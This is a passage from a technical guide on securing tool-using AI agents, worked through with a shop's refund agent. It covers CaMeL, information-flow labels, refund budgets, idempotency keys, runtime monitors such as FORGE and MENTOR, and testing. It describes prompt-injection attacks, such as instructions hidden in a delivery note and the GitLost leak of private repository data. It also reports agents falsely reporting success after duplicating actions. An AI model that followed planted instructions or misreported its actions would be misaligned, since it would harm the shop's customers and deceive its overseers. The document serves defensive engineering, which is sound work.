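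Suppose a support worker asks the staff agent to tell a customer when order 48211 will arrive. The plan is to call `get_order` and then `send_message`. An instruction hidden in the delivery note can't add a refund, because the plan doesn't include one. But the model still writes the message after reading the note, so the note can change the message's content.

This pattern would have prevented GitLost if the agent had planned from the workflow's instructions alone and those instructions didn't call for reading private repositories. It wouldn't have protected a workflow meant to consult the organisation's repositories and answer the issue, because the plan would already include reading private repositories and commenting publicly. The attacker would only need to influence what the agent read and what it posted.

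In the dual-model pattern, one model reads untrusted text without access to tools, and another uses tools without reading that text. This prevents the text from determining which tool is called next. But it doesn't restrict who can receive the text, so the model that uses tools could still mistakenly put one customer's address into a message to another customer.

### Following one value through CaMeL

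*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL. In this system, a planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before every tool call.

For the request about order 48211, the program might look roughly like this:

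```python
order = get_order(48211)
day = ask_reader("Which day will it arrive?",
                 order.delivery_note, answer_type=date)
text = "Your order should arrive on " + str(day)
send_message(48211, text)
```

Here `ask_reader` calls the model that has no tools. The delivery date passes through the program as follows:

1. `get_order` returns the order. The interpreter records that the delivery note came from outside the shop, and that only the shop's staff and this customer may read it.
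2. The reading model finds a date in the note. The interpreter gives `day` the same source and the same permitted readers as the note.
3. The program joins `day` to a sentence that the planning model wrote. The result, `text`, now has two sources, the worker's request and the note. Its permitted readers are still the staff and this customer.
4. Before `send_message` runs, the policy looks up who will receive a message about order 48211. That person is among the permitted readers, so the call goes ahead.

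The bookkeeping follows a simple rule. If the program computes a value *v* from *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ, then

sources(*v*) = sources(*v*₁) ∪ … ∪ sources(*v*ₙ)

readers(*v*) = readers(*v*₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(*v*ₙ)

and the policy allows a message only if every recipient is in readers(*v*). If the program had mixed in the address from somebody else's order, the customer on order 48211 would no longer be a permitted reader. The interpreter would then block the message or ask the worker.

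A deceptive note can still supply the wrong date, but it can't make the program call `refund_order` or send the message to someone else, because the planning model wrote those parts of the program before the note was read.

Data can also leak through the program's choices. Suppose the program sends one prepared message if an order is worth more than $50 and a different one otherwise. Neither message contains the total, but the recipient learns something about it. CaMeL has a strict mode that treats everything inside such a branch as depending on the condition. This prevents the leak but also blocks more programs that are harmless.

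### What CaMeL costs

In the original tests, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. That was a good result for 2025, when few defences offered any guarantee.

In later tests by the ToolFence researchers, CaMeL took more than a minute per task, about 13 times as long as an undefended agent. A customer in a chat probably wouldn't wait that long, but a shop that answers emails overnight could easily accept the delay.

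CaMeL is also poorly suited to some work, such as operating a computer through its screen, where an agent normally looks at each new screen before deciding where to click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster and colleagues had a planning model write a complete plan in advance, with branches for what might appear on the screen. On the OSWorld benchmark, this kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers could still change what the screen showed to push the agent into the wrong branch, so the system needed further defences.

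Labels on data can be lost when one agent passes the data to another. CaMeL's interpreter tracks the history of values in the program it runs. If that program passes a summary to another agent as ordinary text, the second agent receives the words without the record of who may read them, so the software that connects the agents has to pass on the labels too. GitHub's gateway can serve a main agent and separate helper sessions while tracking what each has read, so a helper that reads a private file doesn't automatically restrict the others. But if the helper then reports the file's contents to the main agent, the report has to carry the same restriction.

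### Labelling everything the agent has read

CaMeL needs the whole program before it starts, but Fides, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), lets the planning model choose its next call after seeing earlier results. Fides labels each piece of data by how confidential and trustworthy it is, and keeps a running label for the model's whole context. The context becomes less trusted when the model reads a stranger's ticket and more confidential when it reads a private order.

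Before each call, ordinary software compares the labels with a policy. It might refuse a refund if untrusted text has entered the context, or refuse a message if the recipient may not see everything the model has read. To avoid tainting the context unnecessarily, Fides can store a result in a variable and let the model pass it on without reading it. If the model needs to know something about the result, it can ask an isolated model for an answer in a fixed form.

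GitHub took a similar approach. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from the company's research group, sets out the rules. Let *S* be a set of secrecy tags, which record what private sources data came from, and *I* a set of integrity tags, which record who has vouched for it. An agent may read a resource only if

*S*(resource) ⊆ *S*(agent) and *I*(resource) ⊇ *I*(agent),

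and may write to it only if

*S*(agent) ⊆ *S*(resource) and *I*(resource) ⊆ *I*(agent).

In GitLost, the agent would have a secrecy tag for the private repository after reading the README. A public issue has no secrecy tags, so the rule would forbid the agent from commenting on it, however the attacker phrased the request.

A small program compares the tags without interpreting them. Separate software for each data source, such as GitHub or Jira, assigns the tags. When GitHub Next wrote its account, the system tracked secrecy but didn't enforce it, so it couldn't yet prevent leaks between repositories. The gateway's newer check on public outputs partly enforces it.

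Labelling the whole context also avoids PACE's problem with paraphrased values. Under Fides or GitHub's rules, the software treats everything the model writes as private, no matter how much the model rewords a private file.

The same caution also blocks harmless output. Suppose an agent reads a private planning document and then tries to tell a stranger that a fix for their bug is planned for the next release. That message may be safe to publish, but the rule forbids it because the agent's context contains private data.

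### Exceptions that release data

People therefore need two kinds of exception. A release exception lets data go somewhere the labels would normally forbid. The other kind lets an outsider's text reach an agent that normally reads only trusted content. An attacker who can trigger either kind can bypass the labels.

GitHub's documentation describes several ways to trust more content, and the gateway has its own settings for releasing private data.

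| Exception | What it permits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Allow all private-to-public flows | Private data can go to public outputs | A hijacked agent can repeat GitLost |
| Exempt a named server | An agent that has read private data can write through that server | Somebody exempts a server whose output strangers can read |
| Approval label on an issue | The agent can read an outsider's issue | A maintainer approves it without noticing an instruction |
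| Thumbs-up or heart from a maintainer | The agent can read the comment | The maintainer meant only "I agree" |
| Trusted user or bot | The agent can read everything that account posts | Somebody takes over the account, or the bot quotes a stranger |

The blanket exception is the most dangerous. GitHub's strict mode rejects it but still accepts a list of exempt servers, which leaves the limit on readable repositories in place. A reviewer should ask why each server is on that list and who can read what it publishes.

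Reactions look harmless, so reviewers worry about them less than they should. People have used a thumbs-up on GitHub for years to show agreement, but once an author enables this feature, the same click also marks the comment as safe for an agent to read. Approval labels are clearer because a maintainer has to choose one with a name such as "safe-for-agent". With either method, a reviewer should check whether the approval still applies if the outsider later edits the text.

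GitHub also treats everything in a private repository as approved. If a company automatically copies customers' emails into a private issue tracker, a stranger's words get the same trust as an employee's.

The shop can put its routine exceptions into predefined procedures. For example, a courier needs the customer's name and address, but the agent doesn't. A procedure called `book_courier(order_id)` could read these from the database and send them to the courier the shop has chosen. The agent would get back only a confirmation. The shop would still release private data, but a reviewer could see exactly which fields go out and who receives them.

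Free-text messages are harder to control because no fixed rule can decide whether every sentence is suitable. The staff agent could show the support worker any message the policy blocks, along with the recipient and the orders whose data may be in it. If the policy blocked 2% of 1,000 messages a day, workers would have 20 to check. At 20%, they would have 200, and many workers would probably start approving messages without reading them. The shop would do better to stop returning data that the agent rarely needs, so that the policy blocks fewer messages.

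## Limiting sequences and totals of permitted calls

Suppose the warehouse sometimes forgets to scan a returned parcel, so the shop gives its staff agent a fourth procedure, `mark_returned(order_id)`, to correct the record. An agent that can call both this and `refund_order` can mark any order as returned and then refund it. When a manager is signed in, a hijacked agent could again refund all 50,000 orders, instead of only those already recorded as returned, about 1,000 orders worth $60,000. A reviewer could miss this by reading each procedure alone. `mark_returned` moves no money, so the reviewer would probably approve it, and `refund_order` looks well limited because it pays only for parcels recorded as returned.

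GitLost also combined two permitted steps, a read and then a public comment. A check on a single call easily misses such combinations. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a check inside an email tool has access to the recipient but not to the earlier step that supplied the address, so a planted recipient can look the same as one the user asked for.

If there are only a few procedures, a reviewer can look for these combinations by hand. For each condition a procedure checks, the reviewer lists everything else that can make it true. Here the list contains the warehouse scanner and `mark_returned`, so the shop should leave `mark_returned` to warehouse staff. But the work grows quickly, because 3 procedures make only 3 pairs, while 30 make 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three.

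### Whether a permission can reach the wrong person

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether an algorithm could do a review like this for any system. Their model is a table called an access matrix. It has a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object (such as a file), and each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. Users can change the table only by calling commands. A command that lets people share their files would look roughly like this:

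```
command share(sender, reader, file)
  if sender owns file
  then add "read" to (reader, file)
```

A command's conditions can test only whether certain rights are present. Its operations can add or remove a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, could put a particular right into a cell that didn't have it. Since people often share files on purpose, the reviewer first removes the subjects who can be trusted with the right.

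Harrison and colleagues proved that this question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system. Their proof uses Turing machines, simple model computers that can run any algorithm. No algorithm can tell for every Turing machine whether it will ever reach its final state. The proof shows how to write commands that make the access matrix imitate any such machine. Subjects represent the cells of the machine's tape, and rights record the symbols on the tape and the machine's current state. A certain right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, so an algorithm that could always detect leaks could also tell whether each Turing machine will reach its final state.

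The question is decidable if every command performs only one operation. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* (Tripunitara and Li, 2006) corrects an error in the part of the proof that bounds how hard this case is. Few real systems are this simple, because even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. The question is also decidable for systems that can't create subjects or objects, but the computation may take impractically long. Some useful designs are much easier. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* notes that Jones, Lipton and Snyder described one for which the time needed grows only in proportion to the system's size.

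A reviewer can still settle the question for one small set of tools, despite the general result. The shop's original three procedures never change anyone's permissions, so no sequence of calls can give the agent a new one. With `mark_returned` added, the reviewer can treat "returned" as a right that an order gains. Orders don't affect each other, so the reviewer only needs to check one order, which is either returned or not and either refunded or not. A search of those four combinations finds the problem immediately.

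The result matters more for an agent that can create other agents, pass permissions to them or register new tools. A builder who wants a reviewable bound should leave those abilities out or use a design with a known practical algorithm.

Even a complete answer to the safety question wouldn't protect the shop's money, because the model covers whether somebody can obtain a right but not how often they use it.

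### How refunds add up

Suppose the shop allows three refunds of up to $100 in each conversation. The table shows the most the shop could lose in a day if an attacker hijacked all 1,000 conversations.

| Limit | Calculation | Largest daily loss |
|---|---|---|
| Three refunds of up to $100 per conversation | 1,000 × 3 × $100 | $300,000 |
| Refunds capped at the amount paid, with one $60 order per conversation | 1,000 × $60 | $60,000 |
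| One $5,000 budget shared by all conversations | None needed | $5,000 |

Under the first two limits, the possible losses grow with the shop's traffic. If an attacker opened another 1,000 conversations, both losses would double. GitHub's cap on writes per run has the same weakness, because it doesn't limit the number of runs. The shared budget stays at $5,000 however many conversations there are.

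If the shop normally pays 50 refunds of $60 a day, or $3,000, the budget leaves room for 33 more. After a holiday, genuine refunds may exceed the budget, and staff will have to handle the rest. An attacker could also use up the budget in the morning and make honest customers wait. The shop should still accept these problems, since a delayed refund costs far less than a fraudulent one.

A daily budget resets every morning, so an attacker could take $150,000 if nobody looked at the refunds for 30 days. The shop should alert a person well before spending reaches the limit, say at $4,000.

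All the agents also have to share one budget. In *AGATE*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that can limit how much an agent spends under each grant of permission, but they acknowledge that separate limits don't enforce a global one. If the shop ran ten agents and gave each its own daily budget of $5,000, it could lose $50,000 a day.

### Checking and reserving in one step

Zhou and Zhang give an example of how agents can exceed a shared limit while each stays within its own. A user authorises an agent to buy one item. The agent passes the job to two purchasing agents and permits each to buy one. Each buys one as instructed, so the user gets two.

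Their remedy is for an agent to reserve the purchase before making it. Once the first agent has reserved the only permitted item, none is left for the second. The check and the reservation have to be one indivisible step, because otherwise both agents could check at the same moment, find one item available and reserve it.

The shop's budget could fail in the same way. Suppose $60 is left and 20 conversations request a $60 refund at once. If each call reads the remaining budget before any of them updates it, all 20 refunds go through, for a total of $1,200. A database can prevent this by checking and reserving in a single statement:

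```sql
UPDATE refund_budget
   SET reserved = reserved + amount
 WHERE day = current_date
   AND reserved + amount <= 5000;

IF NOT FOUND THEN
  RAISE EXCEPTION 'refund budget used up';
END IF;
```

Under PostgreSQL's default settings, the first call locks the day's row while updating it. The next call waits, then rechecks the condition against the new total. If the day has no row, the procedure refuses every refund, which staff will notice quickly.

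Every refund now has to wait for the same row. At 1,000 conversations a day nobody would notice the delay, but a company paying thousands of refunds a second would. That company could divide the budget among several rows, though a call might then fail because its row had run out of money while another still had some.

### Calls that may already have worked

When a call times out, the agent often can't tell whether it took effect. The request may have been lost on the way, or the service may have completed it and only the reply was lost. In the second case, Zhou and Zhang's purchasing agent would buy a second item if it retried the call.

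Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models in 25,930 trials with six simulated services, including billing and email. When the service had completed the request but the reply was lost, leading models told to act exactly once almost always checked for the action before retrying, and duplicated it in 0.5% of trials. When the first request was still on its way, the same models duplicated the action in 56% of trials, because they looked for it, found nothing and tried again before the first request arrived. When the network delivered a request twice, 74% of their trials ended with duplicates.

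Better reasoning can't fully solve this, because a lost request and a delayed one look identical at first. Both produce a timeout and then no sign of the action. An agent that always completes the task after a lost request must retry at some point, so it will also retry before a delayed request arrives if the delay is long enough.

The usual remedy for duplicates is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same when a caller repeats a request. The service carries out only one request per key. In Li's tests, accepting a key on every write reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. In the remaining cases, the agent had sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key when it retried. The shop can't rely on agents to report duplicates, because they reported success in 90% of the trials in which they had caused one.

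Models sometimes fail to reuse a valid key. In *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called a second, unnecessary key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models reused the valid key every time. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may also plan again after a timeout and split the request or switch to a different tool, so that the second attempt no longer matches the first.

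The shop's server should therefore supply the key. `refund_order` already stops a second full refund, because the total can't exceed what the customer paid. But it would allow three $20 refunds for the same damaged item on a $60 order. If the server gives each customer complaint a number and the refund log accepts only one refund per number, a repeated call pays nothing, even if the agent changes the amount to $19.

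If the payment company doesn't answer, the shop should keep the $20 reserved until it learns what happened. Taking away the agent's permission in the meantime would block a retry but wouldn't cancel the first request.

### Forbidding combinations of actions

A monitor outside the model can also keep a record of the agent's calls and refuse any call that would complete a forbidden combination. The monitor compares each proposed call with a finite record instead of predicting every possible future, so undecidability isn't an obstacle.

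*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) uses a list of forbidden pairs of actions, such as reading confidential documents and sending messages outside the company. A monitor that handles calls one at a time will refuse whichever action in a pair comes second. If every outcome the owner wants to prevent requires both actions in at least one listed pair, no permitted sequence can produce any of those outcomes.

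This guarantee depends heavily on the list being complete. In 544 data-stealing cases from the InjecAgent benchmark, no attack succeeded with the full list, but 39.9% succeeded when Muruaga removed one pair. The monitor also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed on AgentDojo by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 when a simulated person could approve some of the refused calls. An attacker could still evade the monitor by splitting the two actions between sessions, because the record covers only one session.

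The shop's staff agent reads private orders and writes to customers all day, so a rule against pairing the two would stop nearly all its work.

### FORGE's record of causes

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective monitor called FORGE. It records messages, tool calls and results as events, and links each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. Before an action runs, FORGE follows these links backward and applies the owner's rules.

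The rules are in Datalog, a logic language in which checking a finite set of facts always produces an answer. If the shop wanted an inspection before every refund, it could write:

```
Inspected(e) :- InspectionResult(e).
Inspected(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Inspected(d).
Deny(a)      :- Refund(a), not Inspected(a).
```

The first two lines find every event that depends on an inspection, directly or through other events. The third blocks any refund that doesn't depend on one. An inspection of any order satisfies this rule, so a real version would also have to compare the order numbers.

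The links are most useful when several agents work at once, because FORGE can ignore earlier events that couldn't have affected the action. They help less with one agent in one long conversation, because FORGE treats each model reply as depending on everything in the model's context, so the linked record is close to an ordinary log.

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on several kinds of work:

| Measure | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
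|---|---|---|
| Airline customer-service tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Retail customer-service tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Unauthorised look-ups of drug labels in 15 trials | 40 | 0 |
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed without attacks | 83.7% | 62.5% |

The customer-service agents faced no attacker, but they sometimes broke the company's rules by mistake. When FORGE refused a call, it gave the reason, and the agent could often correct itself. The improvement came mostly from tasks in which FORGE had refused at least one call. These tests used models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and newer models may make fewer mistakes for FORGE to catch.

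In the drug-label test, agents had to get a supervisor's approval before searching a US government database. They reached the correct answer in all 15 trials both with and without FORGE, but the average time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds because refused agents had to ask for approval and try again. FORGE hindered agents much more in AgentDojo, where it stopped nearly all the attacks but agents also completed about a quarter fewer of their ordinary tasks.

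Datalog has no built-in notion of time, so whoever writes the rules would have to track timestamps to enforce a limit such as "$5,000 a day". The shop should keep its budget in the database and use a monitor like FORGE for rules about the order of calls.

### MENTOR's required steps

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) found in *MENTOR* that agents often repeated a blocked call instead of looking for a permitted one. Their system, also called MENTOR, therefore suggests what to do next when it blocks a call.

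MENTOR starts from a company's written manual. Language models translate it into temporal logic, which describes the order in which events may happen. For the shop's inspections, the rule for an order *o* would be

¬refund(*o*) **W** inspected(*o*).

The **W** means "weak until". The agent can't refund the order until somebody has inspected it, and can never refund it if nobody does. A second kind of rule requires an event, such as a reply to the customer, and MENTOR won't let the agent finish until that event has happened. Separate rules check parameters, such as the amount.

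MENTOR uses these rules to identify in advance which calls would make it impossible to finish the task correctly. If the agent requests a refund too early, MENTOR blocks the call and suggests the inspection instead.

Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it as a success only if all five runs followed the manual. GPT-5.4 mini's score rose from 34% to 61% on airline tasks and from 21% to 40% on retail tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved less, from 55% to 64% on airline tasks and from 23% to 26% on retail tasks. Weak models gained the most. Llama 3.1 went from 0% to 76% on a set of banking tasks.

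These scores still include many failures, and MENTOR can enforce only what the translation contains. The researchers needed a strong model, Claude Opus 5, to translate the manuals well, and even its translations aren't guaranteed to be correct. While the agent works, another model converts the task and some of the tool results into facts that the rules can use, and this model can also make mistakes. MENTOR doesn't check what an agent writes to people, and the researchers say it doesn't suit work that involves talking to them. The shop could use it for a program that processes refunds overnight, but not for the customer chat.

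### Evidence from chains of ordinary steps

AGATE also collected 153 records of attack chains, covering both single-step attacks and attacks that combine several ordinary operations. In each record, an agent either carried out the attack or refused.

One comparison suggests that models are worse at recognising an attack when every step looks routine. In 23 scenarios that made the attacker's purpose visible, agents carried out the attack in 12 of 46 runs and refused in 24. In 26 others that used routine wording, they carried it out in 23 of 52 runs and refused in 9. The two groups involved different tasks and scoring methods, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. The collection also can't be used to estimate how common such attacks are, because the researchers added some chains only after an agent had carried them out. Still, builders have a good reason not to rely on the model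 to judge a sequence.

AGATE checks who authorised each action and where its data came from. It looks for text that the agent has copied from a protected source. Ordinary work also involves such copying, and AGATE refused at least one call in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. It can also miss an attack. In one case, it refused a call but allowed a new one after the agent changed the call's parameters.

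### Events the monitor doesn't record

A rule that depends on past actions can fail if the record of those actions is incomplete. FORGE can't detect an action that bypasses the software it monitors, such as a direct network connection. If one function starts several tasks at once, FORGE may also apply a rule before it has recorded them all. In one AGATE test, an effect occurred about 25 seconds after the tool had finished, and the monitor recorded no event for it.

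The shop also has to keep the log running. Muruaga's monitor blocks every action when it can't reach its log. This is safe, but a log failure stops all the agents. If the monitor let calls through instead, an attacker would have a reason to make the log fail.

Each night, a program could compare the shop's refund log with the payment company's own list of payments, which the shop's agents can't affect. If a payment appears only on the company's list, money left by a route the monitor doesn't cover, and the shop should stop automatic refunds until somebody finds that route.

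## Testing whether the limits hold

The shop's nightly comparison with the payment company's records would catch a refund that bypassed the monitor, but only after the money had gone. Before customers talk to the agent, the shop should test whether the agent's permissions, ownership checks and budget work, which a week of good behavior would not show.

### Comparing the controls with the policy

Zhou and Zhang offer a standard for judging this. Let *P* be a policy that somebody has approved, and *M*(*P*) the credentials and rules that put it into practice. *E*(*M*(*P*)) is the set of all effects those controls allow. A mapping α translates each effect into the policy's terms, and ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. The controls preserve the policy if

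α(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧.

Suppose the policy permits refunds only on the signed-in customer's returned orders, but a developer has left the agent's login with permission to update the orders table. The controls then allow the agent to raise the refunded total on any order, including other customers' orders, where the policy forbids refunds. The shop fails the test even if the agent has never used the permission.

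In the containment condition *R* ⊆ *B* ⊆ *A*, this means checking that *R* lies inside *A*, where *A* is the policy. For a limit such as $5,000 a day, the sets contain whole histories of calls. A system that refuses everything also passes this check, so the shop has to test separately that honest customers can get refunds.

Software can check the condition mechanically if:

- the policy and the descriptions of the tools' effects use a restricted language, such as Datalog or conditions over finite sets of values;
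- the mapping includes every record or recipient that an argument might refer to, so that an address that might be a mailing list counts as everyone on the list;
- isolation prevents any effect that bypasses the controls.

Much of `refund_order` suits such a check. Whether it issues a refund depends partly on three yes-or-no facts: whether the order belongs to the customer, the payment has cleared and the warehouse has scanned the parcel. Only one of the eight possible combinations should allow a refund. The text of `send_message` doesn't suit this check, because nobody can write a finite condition for "an appropriate reply".

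### What the agent did and what it could have done

Most tests record what an agent did. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may not use its excessive access during a normal run, and that the run may never include the timeouts or simultaneous requests that expose other flaws. If the shop's agent handled 1,000 test conversations without opening the staff records, the log would not show whether its login could read them, but a query of the database's permissions would.

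They suggest causing the awkward conditions on purpose, for example by revoking a permission while two agents are retrying the same purchase. They also recommend separate counts of blocked attempts, successful violations and permitted requests that the system wrongly refused. An overall pass rate would hide the differences between them.

### Listing the procedures and their owners

A review can start with everything the agent's login can run. In PostgreSQL, this query lists it:

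```sql
SELECT p.oid::regprocedure AS procedure,
       p.proowner::regrole AS owner,
       p.prosecdef         AS definers_rights,
       p.proconfig         AS settings
  FROM pg_proc p
  JOIN pg_namespace n ON n.oid = p.pronamespace
 WHERE has_function_privilege('shop_agent', p.oid, 'EXECUTE')
   AND n.nspname NOT IN ('pg_catalog', 'information_schema');
```

The result for the shop should have three rows. A fourth row could be an old version of `refund_order` with different parameter types, or a warehouse function that everyone can still execute by default. The last column shows whether each procedure fixes its search path. The reviewer should also check that the login has no permissions on tables.

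### Finding definer's rights

Procedures with definer's rights need the closest reading. Oracle's system views that list procedures have an `AUTHID` column, which contains `DEFINER` for definer's rights and `CURRENT_USER` for invoker's rights. Definer's rights are the default, so a procedure is also marked `DEFINER` if its developer never considered which to use.

The reviewer should also look for triggers. A trigger is code that the database runs automatically, for example whenever a table is updated. In Oracle, triggers always have definer's rights, so if the orders table has one, every refund also runs the trigger's code with the privileges of the trigger's owner.

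A role attached to a definer's-rights procedure is another reason to examine the procedure closely. According to Oracle, developers attach a role only if the procedure builds SQL at run time, which is where injection flaws occur.

A reviewer learns little about permissions from seeing that a procedure compiles. When Oracle compiles an invoker's-rights procedure, it checks the fixed statements as if the procedure had definer's rights, and applies the caller's privileges only when the procedure runs. Tests therefore have to run under the agent's own login.

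### Listing the effects

The reviewer next writes down everything each procedure can read, change or send. Side effects are easy to miss.

| Procedure | Intended effect | Effect a reviewer could miss |
|---|---|---|
| `get_order` | Returns the status, total and delivery day of the customer's order | An error message can reveal other data |
| `refund_order` | Pays the customer and records the refund | It uses up the budget for other customers and runs any trigger on the table |
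| `send_message` | Sends text to the customer | It saves a copy that another agent may read |

The shop can't read the payment company's code. For services like this, Zhou and Zhang suggest studying the published interface, doing trial runs in a sandbox, tracking outgoing data and checking what comes back. A trial refund might show that the company also emails the customer. The reviewer should mark any uncertain effects and check the list again when the service changes.

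### Testing the refusals

The specification for safe outputs, GitHub's system for separating an agent's requests from the writes, describes five classes of test. The shop could adapt all of them.

| Class | What GitHub's tests cover | A test for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Valid requests, errors and limits | Refund $60 on a returned order and confirm that the customer gets $60 once |
| Security | Prompt injection and attempts to evade limits | Hide an instruction in a delivery note and record the calls that follow |
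| Protocol | The format of requests and errors | Send a word where the amount should be |
| Configuration | Valid, invalid and default settings | Remove the setting that supplies the customer's identity and confirm that every call fails |
| Target regression | Where the target comes from | Sign in as one customer and request another customer's order |

Except in the security tests, the tester should send calls directly to the server without using the model. A well-behaved model may never request another customer's order, so a test that relies on it could miss that the server doesn't check who owns an order.

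GitHub's specification requires the target tests but only recommends most of the other coverage. The tests must also confirm that the software aborts if the target it identifies differs from the authorised one, unless the author lets the agent choose. GitHub added the target rules one operation at a time, publishing separate revisions for adding labels, removing labels and updating issues on 12 September 2026. Nine days later it added the requirement for systematic tests. When each operation has its own code for the same rule, testing one operation doesn't verify the others.

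The specification gives exact cases for limits. If the maximum is three, three requests should all succeed. If there are four, the software should reject all four, because carrying out only some might leave things inconsistent. A test that checked only whether the fourth request failed would not catch software that wrongly carried out the first three.

A refusal test should also confirm the reason for the refusal. GitHub's specification uses the code E007 both for a comment that mentions too many people and for an error from GitHub's own interface. A test that checks only for E007 could pass because the network was down. The shop's test should also read the refund total and the payment record afterward, since a procedure could return an error after paying.

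GitHub checks some limits twice, once when the agent makes a request and again before the write. To test the later check, the tester needs to bypass the earlier one, for example by giving the write job a file written by hand. Otherwise the later check could be broken for months without anyone noticing.

Some of the automated checks that GitHub lists only confirm that certain code is present, such as a call to a function that cleans text. They are easy to run after every change, but they don't test whether the function works. GitHub still lists a formal conformance suite as future work.

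### Reading the logs

After launch, the reviewer should read the records of both refused and completed calls. A burst of refusals may mean that someone is attacking the agent or that a rule is blocking honest customers. GitHub requires each item an agent creates to link to the run that produced it, and the shop could similarly store the conversation's number with each refund.

Refusal tests can't find every problem. GitHub recommends monitoring and periodic review to catch plausible but inappropriate content that stays within the limits. For example, the shop's agent might wrongly tell a customer that no refund is due. No procedure should refuse that message, so a person has to read a sample of the agent's messages.

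If 1% of 1,000 daily messages were wrong in this way, someone who read 50 at random each day would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one on the first day and a 92% chance over five days. The shop could start before launch by running the agent in a preview mode like GitHub's, which lists the writes an agent would have made without making them. But preview mode doesn't test the permissions of the login that makes the real writes.

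### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the shop makes 500 independent attempts to hijack the agent and none succeeds. If each attempt had a probability *p* of success, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰. The highest rate compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes that chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.6%.

If no attempts succeed, the upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. If all 1,000 daily conversations were attacks of the same kind, up to about six a day could succeed, and at $120 each the shop could lose about $720 a day. If only ten conversations a day were attacks, one might succeed about every 17 days. Lowering this limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a success.

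The calculation doesn't cover an adaptive attacker, who learns from each failure and changes the attack. A rate of 0.6% could mean that every wording has a small chance of working, or that six wordings in every 1,000 work every time. In the second case, an attacker who found one of those six could keep reusing it.

Permission checks don't have this weakness. If the database rejects an update to the orders table from the agent's login, it will reject the same statement tomorrow, whatever text led the model to send it. The shop should therefore test the database directly and use statistics to judge the model. Uppala's zeros for forbidden tools also came from this kind of limit, whereas ToolFence's zero on AgentDojo depends more on which attacks the researchers tried.

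### Attacks on agents with real privileges

Attack rates can be very high when nothing outside the model limits it. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) connected agents to ten real MCP servers with 122 tools for managing cloud infrastructure, databases, email and files. Many earlier benchmarks used simplified tools written for the test.

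A language model generated 100 ordinary requests, which needed an average of 5.67 tools each, and 50 malicious requests with plausible reasons attached. The researchers paired each ordinary request with five randomly chosen malicious ones, which made 500 cases per model and setting. The agent either chose each step after seeing the last result (the ReAct setting) or wrote a plan first.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, step by step | Attacks that succeeded, with a plan |
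|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

These results don't show that the plan-then-execute pattern Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe fails, because in that pattern software enforces the sequence of calls, while here the plan only guided the model. The models sometimes asked for confirmation before an action that could cause permanent damage, but they were more likely to go ahead with actions that looked minor, such as changing the status of an unfinished task.

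Zhang and colleagues added no existing defences because they wanted to measure the models' own resistance. The agents had no filter for planted instructions, no check on their plans and no fine-grained limits on their privileges. The 90.55% therefore measures how often these models misused access they had, and doesn't measure how often a well-designed limit fails. The 500 cases also reuse 50 attacks about ten times each, so they aren't 500 independent attempts.

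Anthropic's results for Opus 5 suggest that newer models resist injection much better, but the shop should still estimate its possible losses assuming a hijacking will succeed. It could run the same attacks with and without its limits and count the actual refunds and disclosures in each case.

### Compiling a written policy into a gate

Many companies already have a written policy for staff, and it would save work if software could turn that into limits for an agent. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that does this. It produces a gate, which is ordinary software that allows or blocks each tool call, in four steps:

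1. Software splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model turns each clause into possible rules, choosing from a fixed list of conditions. It does this five times, and the compiler later keeps the rules that appear in most of the attempts.
3. Software checks whether each rule can work with the available tools, and repairs or rejects those that can't.
4. The compiler writes out the remaining rules with the clauses they came from.

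The checks in step 3 catch mistakes that would stop an agent from working. A retail shop's policy required the agent to authenticate each customer at the start. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that did the authenticating. The compiler exempted those two tools from the rule. It repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% for the retail shop for structural faults like this. In a separate experiment with all the checks turned off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could never have worked.

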